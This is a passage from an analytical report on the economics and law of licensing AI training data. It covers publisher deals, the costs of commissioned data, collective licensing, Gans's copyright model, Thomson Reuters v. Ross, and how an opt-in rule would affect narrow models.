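| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years from 2026 |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | From 2024 |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | From 2025 |
| Axel Springer (*Politico*, *Bild*) | OpenAI | About $13 million a year | Three years from 2023 |
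| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5–10 million a year | From 2024 |
| Wiley (academic books and journals) | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million | Not stated |
| Informa (Taylor & Francis) | Microsoft | $10 million at first, then recurring fees | Until 2027 |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year | From 2026 |

The reported terms don't include word counts, so the share of a training set these deals could supply has to be estimated. A large newspaper that published 200 articles a day, averaging 800 words, for 50 years would have an archive of about 2.9 billion words, or 3.9 billion tokens. Forty such archives would hold roughly 160 billion tokens, about half of one per cent of the 30 trillion on which Microsoft pretrained its 2026 model. The investor Tunguz writes in *Selling Data for AI May Be Publishers' Salvation* that Reddit licenses "billions of words". Even 100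 billion words would add less than another half per cent.

Unannounced deals could raise the total. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public deals and reports a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private ones for each public one. At the lower figure, there would be about 4,500 private deals. If each supplied a tenth of a newspaper archive, they would add about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of Microsoft's total. Licensed text may also be more useful per token than ordinary web text, as newspapers were in the Norwegian experiments, but it still couldn't replace the web.

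The fees cover more than training. Meta's deal with News Corp lets Meta train on the publisher's archives and fetch new stories to answer users' questions, according to *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026). Axel Springer's contract has a one-off payment for training and a larger annual fee, according to *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* (Media and the Machine). Training rights alone therefore cost less than the headline figures suggest.

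### Commissioned data

Companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor recruit people to produce data for AI developers. The work includes writing answers for models to imitate, comparing chatbot replies, and setting problems with answers that a program can check. Increasingly, it also includes building environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a model practises a task and gets a score. The recruits include lawyers, doctors, programmers, chefs and police sergeants.

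Estimates of pay for annotation work of all kinds run from about $1 to $50 an hour. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature on the industry, reports that Surge paid around $30 an hour and that both Surge and Scale faced lawsuits in California over unpaid wages.

The same feature puts AI labs' spending on data at more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it by about five companies. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) gives a lower figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab, but it counts only payments to annotation companies. Environments are a growing expense. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year.

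Nobody has published a total for 2026, but Mercor's accounts suggest rapid growth. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that the company took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, and that about 91 per cent of it came from makers of foundation models, which are large general models that others build on. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, about four times the rate at the end of 2025. These sums include the money Mercor then pays its contractors.

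Very little of this money buys text in bulk. At 10 cents a word, $10 billion would buy 100 billion words, or about 130 billion tokens, which is less than half a per cent of Microsoft's pretraining run. Developers spend the money on post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that this spending probably exceeds the cost of computing for training.

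A licensing requirement would barely affect commissioned data, because the developer can acquire the rights in the contract with the writer. This benefits adapted narrow models as much as general ones. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says companies can start from a capable open model and post-train it with a fraction of the resources needed at the frontier. Mercor sells data for post-training, so it has an interest in the claim, but Cursor used the same method for its coding model.

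### What it would cost to pay every author

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of hiring people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a novel.

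Even at that rate, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model they studied. It would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much for most models, about 300 times as much for GPT-4, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Real writing costs far more. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

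The estimate measures the cost of writing everything again, not the price of a licence. A licence could cost much less than that labour because the works already exist, readers or advertisers have often paid for them, and an author can license the same article to ten developers. It could also cost more than labour at $3.85 an hour, because a publisher whose archive has no substitute can charge whatever the buyer will pay.

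### The price of a trillion tokens

At three quarters of a word per token, a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, or 10 million books of 100,000 tokens each. The table gives six price estimates for that much text. The newspaper row divides OpenAI's $250 million payment to News Corp by the text in ten archives of the size assumed earlier. This overstates the price of training rights because the fee also covers new articles and their display.

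| How the developer gets the text | Assumed price | Cost of 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one copy of each book | $10 a book | $100 million |
| Hires typists at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | 0.2 cents a word | $1.6 billion |
| Licenses newspaper archives | $6,400 per million tokens | $6.4 billion |
| Pays at the rate of the Bartz settlement | $3,000 a book | $30 billion |
| Commissions ordinary prose | 10 cents a word | $75 billion |
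| Commissions text at *Britannica*'s cost | 80 cents a word | $600 billion |

The prices differ by a factor of 6,000, so the legal rule matters more than the number of tokens. The $100 million price applies only where the law lets a buyer scan a lawfully bought copy and train on it, as Judge Alsup's ruling does, and it excludes the cost of scanning.

The largest developers could easily afford the cheapest option. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including $500 million for the final training runs of the models it released. Ten million books, at $100 million, would have added a fifth to the cost of those runs. Budgets have grown a great deal since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The books would cost about 1 per cent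 of that total, though it covers more than training.

Licensing the same trillion tokens at settlement rates would take three quarters of Anthropic's computing budget for a year, and commissioning them would take nearly two years' budget. Microsoft's training set is thirty times larger. Commissioning that much prose would cost $2.25 trillion, which no company could pay. Buying it in the form of 300 million books at $10 each would cost only $3 billion, but there may not be that many different books in the world.

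Specialised collections are much cheaper because they are small. Commissioning a billion tokens of text, roughly the amount of openly licensed German scientific writing, would cost $75 million at 10 cents a word. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual computing budget, but 27 times the cost of training Olmo 3. A narrow developer adapting an existing model might need only 10 million tokens, which would cost $750,000. Experts would charge more than 10 cents a word, so a medical or legal collection could cost several times as much.

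Paying for text would also change how developers use it. Olmo 3's $2.75 million run covered 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, so training on a million tokens once cost about 47 cents. A million tokens of bought books would cost $100, about 200 times as much, and a million commissioned tokens would cost $75,000. A developer paying those prices would reuse and rewrite its text until doing so stopped helping, and only then buy more. Training a model thirty times larger costs about thirty times as much per token, so for the biggest models, bought books would cost only about seven times as much as one training pass over them. Kandpal and Raffel call for research on "price-optimal" models, which would split a fixed budget optimally between text and computing.

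### Owners who can't be found or won't sell

The calculation holds only if every owner is available and willing to sell. Web text has so many owners that reaching them could cost more than paying them. Epoch AI's estimate used an average page of about 1,750 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take about 570 million pages. If each owner had 100 of these pages, the developer would have to deal with 5.7 million owners. At the same price per token as a $10 book, each would earn $17.50. If finding, signing and paying one owner cost $50, administration would cost about $290 million, nearly three times the price of the text.

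Even finding out whom to pay is difficult. Kandpal and Raffel point out that web pages rarely identify their authors in a form that software can read. HTML, the language of web pages, has a tag for the author's name, but few sites use it, and a name alone doesn't tell a developer where to send the money.

Some owners who are easy to find still refuse to license their work. The *New York Times* licenses its articles to Amazon and is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. News Corp, CNN, USA Today Co. and Reddit also license to some AI companies and sue others. Everything-PR sees the lawsuits mostly as bargaining, and Folha de S.Paulo, a Brazilian newspaper, ended its suit by signing a deal with OpenAI in May 2026. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, now asks all bots to stay away unless it has approved them, so that AI companies have to negotiate. Refusals matter most to developers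 of narrow models who depend on one archive.

A developer can pay once for a static archive and train on it for years, but one who needs current news or new software documentation has to keep paying, and the price can rise at renewal. Reddit's chief executive said in 2025 that "every variable has changed" since its early deals, and the company has discussed fees that rise as its content becomes more valuable to AI answers. Renewals would affect developers of general models most because they want recent text on every subject, whereas a developer training a model on old court decisions may never need another archive.

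### Collective licensing

Owners can reduce the cost of dealing with so many people by licensing together. Songwriters already do this through societies that collect fees from radio stations and venues and pass them on. In AI, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group with about 2,200 member publishers, made an agreement in March 2026 with Bria, a company that supplies licensed content. Members choose whether to join, and Bria gives publishers half the revenue, divided according to how often customers use their articles. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine, also shares half its revenue with the more than 500 publications that have joined.

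Marketplaces do a similar job without a common price. Bruell's *Marketplaces Are the Next Frontier in Publisher Deals With AI Companies* describes efforts by Microsoft, Amazon and Dow Jones's Factiva to connect publishers with companies that want their content. Snowflake, a data company, has signed 17 publishers to reported six-figure deals for business customers. The developer of a financial assistant might get everything it needs through one of these marketplaces without negotiating with a newspaper.

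These schemes involve professional publishers, and most of the schemes sell text for use in answers, not for pretraining. People who write blogs or forum posts have almost no one to bargain for them. Vana, a start-up that pools personal data from more than a million users, told Axios that a typical payout is a few dollars. Low payments give individuals little reason to sign up, and an opt-in rule would exclude the data of everyone who didn't.

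An extended collective licence, which the Nordic countries have long used for some purposes, would solve the sign-up problem. A society that represents enough authors in a field can license the works of all authors in that field, including non-members, unless they object. A developer would then pay one organisation for the entire field. This would work like an opt-out rule with a fee, and it would remove far less text from training data than an ordinary opt-in rule.

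Publishers that bargained as a group could also ask for higher prices, which is why the White House's suggestion to relax antitrust law matters to them. According to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, the news industry is fragmented while the buyers are a handful of rich companies, and OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Higher prices would slow developers, but collective licensing would also reduce delays by lowering administrative costs and making refusals less common.

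### Looking text up instead of training on it

A developer who can't train a model on a collection may still be able to use the collection to answer users' questions. In retrieval, software searches the collection for passages related to a question and gives the best ones to the model, which writes an answer from them. The model's weights don't change, and the publisher can withdraw its text at any time.

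Many news deals now supply content for AI products to show users. OpenAI shows summaries and links from the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* in ChatGPT, and Google's News AI pilot covers more than 400 publications. The Associated Press has reportedly agreed to supply live election results to Anthropic's Claude. AI companies increasingly pay publishers by use. If a chatbot paid a tenth of a cent for each answer that used licensed text, and gave a billion such answers a day, it would pay $365 million a year. At the same rate, a legal search tool with 10,000 answers a day would pay $3,650 a year. Payment by use starts small and grows with the product, unlike a flat fee for an archive.

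Retrieval can supply specific knowledge, such as recent events, a drug's side effects or the plot of an obscure novel, but a model still needs pretraining to understand the question and the passage and write a useful answer. Under an opt-in rule, the developer of a general model could use retrieval to recover some of the facts its model never learned, but not the feel for everyday situations that Comma lacked.

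Licensing text for retrieval suits narrow tools better than general ones. A hospital could connect an existing open model to one medical publisher's journals without training on them. In some countries it would need a licence for those journals even under a lenient training rule, since Advocate General Szpunar takes a stricter view of answers that closely follow a retrieved article than of training. But the hospital would deal with only one owner, and the price would depend on how many people used the tool.

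### Would licensing favour the richest companies?

Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of ten organisations' training data, at the very low wage they assumed, with the organisations' annual revenue. The data would cost more than a tenth of revenue for eight of the ten, and more than all of it for three. They support paying authors but conclude that only the wealthiest companies could do so. They suggest lessening the problem with royalties, which a developer would owe only as its model earned money.

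The public deals so far fit that conclusion. OpenAI signed 24 of the 91, nearly twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. A company with a billion users can spread a $50 million fee over all of them, while a start-up has to raise the money before it has any customers. The richest companies also build the most capable general models, so a rule that only they could afford to follow would spare the systems that worry supporters of the original argument.

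Rights holders answer that licensing already works. Kupferschmid (2026), who leads the Copyright Alliance, makes that case for the group in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. The group's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists existing agreements as evidence of "robust and expanding" markets. The number of public deals rose from none in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, then dipped in 2025. Media and the Machine projects 36 for 2026. Quartz cites an estimate that the market for AI training datasets will reach $4.4 billion in 2026. Rights holders also have a legal reason to stress the market's health, because American judges weighing fair use consider whether the copying harms it.

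The licensing market works for large publishers, and newer schemes have begun to serve smaller ones. Marketplaces and usage fees also partly address the complaint about small buyers, at least those who build narrow tools on top of a general model. But existing deals cover a small fraction of the text used to train a general model, and they were made when developers could still get most text for free. A strict rule would raise demand for licences and give owners more power to refuse, so current prices are a poor guide to prices under such a rule.

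### An economic model of small and large AI

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) analyses when copyright protection helps or harms both authors and AI. He calls a model "small" if its developer can identify the content it relies on and negotiate with the owner. Most retrieval systems are small in this sense, as are chatbots that answer questions about one television series. A "large" model uses so much content that nobody can tell in advance what any one work contributes or what harm the model will do to that work's owner. This distinction depends on whether developers can bargain with owners, but it roughly matches the one between narrow and general models.

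In the small case, an author chooses how much to invest in the quality of a work, x. The author and the developer then bargain over whether the developer may train on it and who pays whom. The developer chooses the quality of its AI, y, and both sell their products. The result depends on how much good content reduces the cost of training, γ (gamma), and on leakage, s̄, which is the chance that someone with access to the AI can get the content without buying it.

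If leakage is no more than 2γ, the two sides agree to full use of the work, with or without copyright. If it is higher, they agree on no use, which is one way to understand why Westlaw's owner would not license its material to a rival search tool. When they do agree, copyright changes the author's bargaining position and so the incentive to invest:

without copyright, x = (1 − s̄)/4

with copyright, x = (2 − s̄ + 2γ)/8

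In both cases AI quality is y = 1 + γx, where x is the quality of the content. With γ = 0.5 and s̄ = 0.2, copyright raises x from 0.2 to 0.35 and y from 1.1 to 1.175, because the author expects a share of the value that the work adds to the AI and so writes something better.

The developer of the large model faces too many owners to bargain with. Gans assumes that under copyright the threat of damages stops the developer from using any protected content, so y is 1, compared with 1.1 for the same numbers without copyright. Copyright therefore improves the small model and worsens the large one, which is consistent with the licensing argument.

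Whether society gains is a separate question, because copyright still encourages authors to write. By Gans's calculation, society does better without copyright for large models if

γ > e²/(2(1 − e))

where e is the average leakage across all works. If leakage is 0.2, γ has to exceed only 0.025. If it is 0.8, γ has to exceed 1.6. Copyright is worth its cost only when AI products take a large share of authors' sales.

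These results depend on simplifications. The small case leaves out refusals from spite, lawyers' fees and rival developers, so copyright never delays a deal. The large case leaves out collective licences, which could make bargaining possible again, and cheap substitutes such as a bought book. Because the model has only one AI developer, it also can't show whether licensing would help rich companies outcompete poorer ones.

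Gans proposes a different rule for large models. Developers could train on everything, and an author whose losses exceeded a set threshold could later sue for the lost profits. Authors would have more reason to invest than without copyright, and developers could still use the text. Lowering the threshold would improve both authors' work and the AI trained on it, as long as the developer would still make a profit after paying damages.

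## Where narrow models get their data and how licensing would affect them

In Gans's analysis, the developer of a small AI can bargain with the owner of the content it needs. Many developers of narrow models don't have to bargain, because their data is free for anyone to use. Others need content from a company that doesn't want them as competitors. Whether licensing would slow a narrow model depends on whose data it is trained on and whether it starts from a general model.

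### Measurements that public bodies give away

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, unveiled in 2020, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories have deposited their results since 1971. The organisations that run the archive have given up all rights in it. DeepMind also used databases of protein sequences, the largest of which covers about 2.2 billion. These sequences also come mainly from public research.

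The archive's American managers estimate that solving a structure costs about $100,000 on average. Solving those 170,000 structures again at that rate would cost about $17 billion, but governments and research charities have already paid for most of the work. Protein models have to wait for laboratories to solve new structures, with or without a licensing rule.

Narrow models don't always need less data than general ones. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of ERA5, a record in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combines past observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. That is about 57,000 snapshots of the globe, one every six hours. Each has 227 quantities, such as wind and temperature at different heights, for about a million places. The total of roughly 13 trillion numbers is close to the 15 trillion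 tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, although neighbouring places have similar weather and so add little new information. GraphCast has only 36.7 million parameters but beat the Centre's best conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The Centre lets anyone use ERA5 for any purpose, as long as they credit the source.

American copyright doesn't cover facts, such as the position of an atom or yesterday's temperature. The EU gives makers of databases a separate right against large-scale copying, but the mining exception in Article 4 also applies to that right. Private owners of measurements therefore rely mainly on secrecy and contracts. Drug companies keep thousands of protein structures to themselves, some national weather services sell their local data, and Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 forbid using its predictions to train a rival. A licensing requirement wouldn't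 change these arrangements.

### Code that programmers have already licensed

BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, tested how well a model could perform when trained on code whose licences allow reuse. In 2023 it trained StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, counting repeats, mostly from GitHub projects with such licences. StarCoder matched or beat one of OpenAI's early commercial code models. BigCode also let programmers withdraw their work and built a search tool that checks whether generated code appears in the training data, so that users can credit the author as most of the licences require.

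For StarCoder2, released the following year, BigCode also used files in which it had found no licence, which an opt-in rule would exclude.

A developer could still train a stand-alone code model under an opt-in rule, but the strongest programming assistants are now general models with extra training in software, such as Composer 2. To fix a bug, an assistant has to understand the bug report, the documentation and what the customer wanted, which people write in ordinary language. A model trained only on permissively licensed code would learn ordinary language mainly from comments and discussions between programmers.

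### Picture and music catalogues

Picture libraries hold the rights to enormous collections, so one or two of them can supply enough images to train a generator. Adobe trained the first version of Firefly, released in March 2023, on its own stock library, openly licensed images and works out of copyright. Contributors had accepted terms that allowed this, but some complained that they couldn't opt out. Adobe paid contributors bonuses. Getty Images released a generator trained on its own library later that year.

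Buying a whole catalogue doesn't guarantee that it is free of unlicensed material. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images were made with other AI generators, including Midjourney, and uploaded to Adobe's library by contributors.

In *CommonCanvas* (2023), Gokaslan and colleagues trained image generators on about 70 million Creative Commons pictures instead of using stock libraries or the open web. That was around 3 per cent as many pictures as in the collection behind Stable Diffusion 2. Human raters judged the largest model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2. Some of the licences forbid commercial use, so the full set would not satisfy a strict opt-in rule. The photographs also lacked usable captions, so the team generated them with another model, which had been trained to describe pictures using images scraped from the web.

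Music rights have fewer owners, each with more power. Universal, Sony and Warner own most of the commercially important recordings, and a publisher often holds separate rights to the song itself. The three companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Udio agreed to build a licensed service and stopped letting users download the songs they had made. Warner settled with both start-ups a month later. A third start-up, Klay, signed licences with all three labels before launching its product.

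A developer can avoid dealing with record labels by building a less capable model. Meta trained MusicGen in 2023 on 20,000 hours of music that it owned or had licensed, with most of the tracks from stock libraries. MusicGen generates instrumental pieces from a description, but it doesn't generate vocals.

### Half of a specialist collection

Specialist text often comes under a mixture of licences, even when anyone can read it. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, measured the loss from keeping only the part that is free to reuse. Li's model takes a report of a medical trial and classifies whether a treatment, compared with an alternative, significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference.

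Li further trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a general model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, on reports from an existing research collection. All 2,657 training articles were free to read, but only 1,431 were in the public domain or under a licence that requires only credit. Most of the others were under licences that barred commercial use or adaptation, were covered by a publisher's own terms, or had no stated licence.

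With the same training settings, the model trained on the 1,431 articles scored 1.23 percentage points lower on 1,218 test questions than the model trained on all the articles (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 2.07 points). The filter raised the error rate from 5.9 to about 7.1 per cent, or roughly 15 more wrong answers. Authors who choose an open licence may also run different kinds of trials, so the loss may reflect which articles were missing as well as how many.

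Li published a model trained on the filtered set and kept the full-data model private, because it is legally unsettled whether weights trained on the other articles can carry an open licence. The published model performed slightly but measurably worse, similar to the medical gap that Fan and colleagues found. A company that wanted to use the missing 1,226 articles would need permission from their publishers, which is manageable compared with getting permission for text from across the web.

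### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence needed material from one publisher, its main competitor. Three computer science students founded the company to let lawyers search case law by asking questions in plain language, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Ross had about 10 million court opinions, which are free of copyright, and its software answered each question with passages from them.

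The software still had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then turned to LegalEase Solutions, which worked with a subcontractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant.

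The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Westlaw's editors write the headnotes and link each one to the passage it summarises. The passages graded "great" in the memos were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. Ross had therefore copied the questions and, in effect, much of Westlaw's work in matching headnotes to passages, even though the passages themselves were public.

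Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the case. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury, but in February 2025 he ruled largely for Thomson Reuters. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. Bibas checked them against the court opinions and found 2,243 where no reasonable juror could doubt that the memo writers had copied the headnote.

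On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling. It first held that these headnotes were creative enough to be copyrighted, even though they summarise public documents, because an editor had to choose which points of law mattered and how to express them.

Fair use was the larger dispute. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court weighed the four factors. On the purpose of the copying, Ross argued that it used headnotes only in training, so its users never saw them. The court replied that Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and that Ross used them to build a product that does the same. It called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Earlier decisions had allowed programmers to copy software when they had no other way to make programs work together. Ross, however, could have written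 its questions from its 10 million opinions, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying".

The nature of the headnotes, which are published and largely factual, slightly favoured Ross, but the amount it took did not. Ross took 2,243 of the 28 million headnotes on Westlaw, about one in 12,500, but the court treated each as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed any of them. The effect on the market also counted against Ross, because it had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms had switched.

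Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's software was not generative AI, since it created no new expression, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters had also asked for a narrow ruling. In its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it accepted that other copying by AI companies might be fair use, but not copying to make a commercial substitute.

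The ruling has drawn criticism from people who want wide access to legal texts. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would give their owner control of the idea. The objection has some force, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, and there are only so many ways to state a rule of contract law in 800 characters. Supporters of the ruling can answer that Ross's memo writers chose the headnotes because they differed from the opinions and served as ready-made questions. Several other legal technology companies had also sided with Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms*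 (2025).

Rights holders hope courts will apply the ruling's reasoning to chatbots. Madigan (2026) makes that case for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reach to be tested almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling's emphasis on the final purpose of the copying could hurt the fair use defence for a chatbot that answers legal questions or summarises the news. That reasoning would be harder to apply to the novels, recipes and forum posts in the same model's training data, because most uses of the model don't replace any particular one of them.

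### When the owner is a competitor

A narrow tool is more likely than a general one to compete with the owner of its data, because the best data for a task usually belongs to someone who already does that task. Westlaw's headnotes were good training material for a legal search engine because editors had written them to help lawyers find cases. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had used them to train an AI search function for Westlaw.

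An owner in that position may be unwilling to sell at any price. Suppose a new search tool takes $10 million a year in sales from an established database while charging similar prices. To make up for the loss, the developer would have to pay the owner nearly all of that revenue, leaving too little to run the service. A deal becomes possible only if the tool also finds new customers or costs much less to run. Gans's model leads to the same result when leakage is high. Meta, by contrast, can pay News Corp up to $50 million a year because most of its AI's value doesn't come from newspapers.

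American law may reinforce this difference. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, so lost licence fees shouldn't count against developers. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its own brief that robust licensing markets already exist. If judges side with Sag, having millions of sources will help a general developer's defence. Ross couldn't have used that argument, because it needed only one licence and had already asked for it. American courts could then restrict some narrow tools more than general ones, the opposite of the prediction that licensing would slow general models more.

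A data owner's power to block a developer depends on whether the developer can recreate the data. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its product from the opinions it already had, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* explains. In Ross's day, that would have meant paying lawyers to write thousands of original questions. A start-up today could have a general model read the opinions and write the questions for very little money, though it would then depend on that model instead of Westlaw. This doesn't work when customers want the archive itself, such as a newspaper's past reporting.

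### What an adapted model inherits

Li's results give a rough measure of how much of a narrow model's ability comes from the general model it is built on. Always choosing the most common answer would get 42 per cent of the test questions right. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, got 87.5 per cent with no training on the task, and Li's best model, trained on all the articles, got 94.1 per cent. The general model alone therefore covered about seven-eighths of the gap between 42 and 94.1 per cent. The licence filter lowered the score by about a fortieth of that gap.

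These fractions are approximate. Li built on Qwen3, not Gemma, so the untrained score of the actual base model could be lower. The pretraining data for both general models, which their makers don't publish, may also have included the trials or the test answers. But memorization can't explain most of the result, because the released model got only 51.6 per cent right when Li hid the article. It therefore mainly inherited the ability to read a medical paper.

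That is encouraging for developers who might have to rely on a base model trained only on open text. Research papers are among the best-represented sources in the Common Pile, and Comma did well on science questions. Repeating Li's training with Comma as the base would show how much worse a medical tool performs when its base model also has to follow an opt-in rule. Performance would probably drop more for a tool that gives patients advice in everyday language, because Comma is weakest on everyday situations.

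Delays to general models also matter more for narrow tasks that still have room to improve. Li's best model already gets about 94 per cent of the test questions right, so a better base could add at most about 6 points. Software work has much more room, and Cursor builds each new coding model on the best base it can get. If a rule delayed the next generation of general models by a year, Cursor's progress would be delayed by most of that year, while a tool for sorting trial reports would hardly change.

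Developers of adapted models also depend on other companies' willingness to share. A company that fears lawsuits over its training data might stop publishing its weights, or publish them only in some countries. Li could pay for the computing personally because someone else had done the pretraining. For Olmo 3, the computing alone cost about $2.75 million. In the Norwegian experiments, developers who started from a ready-made base model had little need for protected books and newspapers, an advantage they would lose if new base models became scarce.

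### Small models with well-chosen data

Narrow developers don't always need the largest base model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* compares two models on RefCOCO, a test in which a model outlines the object that a phrase describes, such as one person in a group photograph. The score measures how closely its outline overlaps the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, a broader Google model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4.

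The comparison dates from 2024 and doesn't isolate the effect of good data, because the two models also differ in size and design. In Li's more recent work, the published model, which learned only from permissively licensed articles, got 92.7 per cent of the test questions right, compared with 87.5 per cent for Gemma, which is almost eight times as large. It cost about 30 cents per thousand questions, compared with $2.44 for Gemma. Li gave Gemma no examples from the task, and a few examples or time to reason might have narrowed the gap.

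These results support the claim that narrow models need less data. They also show a weakness in using data rules to limit dangerous abilities. *Data-Centric AI Governance* warns that small models can match large ones in narrow and possibly risky areas if they are trained on the right data. A licensing rule would not stop a developer who already has a small, relevant and legal dataset.

### Four levels of exposure

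Narrow models fall into four groups according to how an opt-in rule would affect them.

| Exposure | Examples | Data and rights | Effect of an opt-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | AlphaFold 2, GraphCast, StarCoder | Public measurements, or code under permissive licences | Little or none |
| Able to buy | Firefly, MusicGen | Catalogues whose owners are willing to sell, or already belong to the developer | Higher costs and less choice |
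| Open to a veto | Ross's search tool, Suno, Udio | Works that one or a few powerful owners control | The developer may have to close or change the product |
| Inheriting | Composer 2, Li's medical model | A general model trained on undisclosed text, plus specialist data | Little at first, then delays if new general models arrive more slowly |

StarCoder belongs in the top row only if courts accept that training satisfies the conditions of permissive licences. Some models belong in more than one group. Li's model inherits from Qwen3 and could improve if Li bought the missing articles. *CommonCanvas* used openly shared photographs but inherited its captions from a model trained on the web.

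Which group a model falls into can depend on the licensing rule. Thomson Reuters would almost certainly reserve its headnotes under an opt-out rule, so a company like Ross would be no better off than under an opt-in rule. Under a compulsory licence, Ross could have trained on the headnotes for a set fee even though Thomson Reuters had refused to sell.
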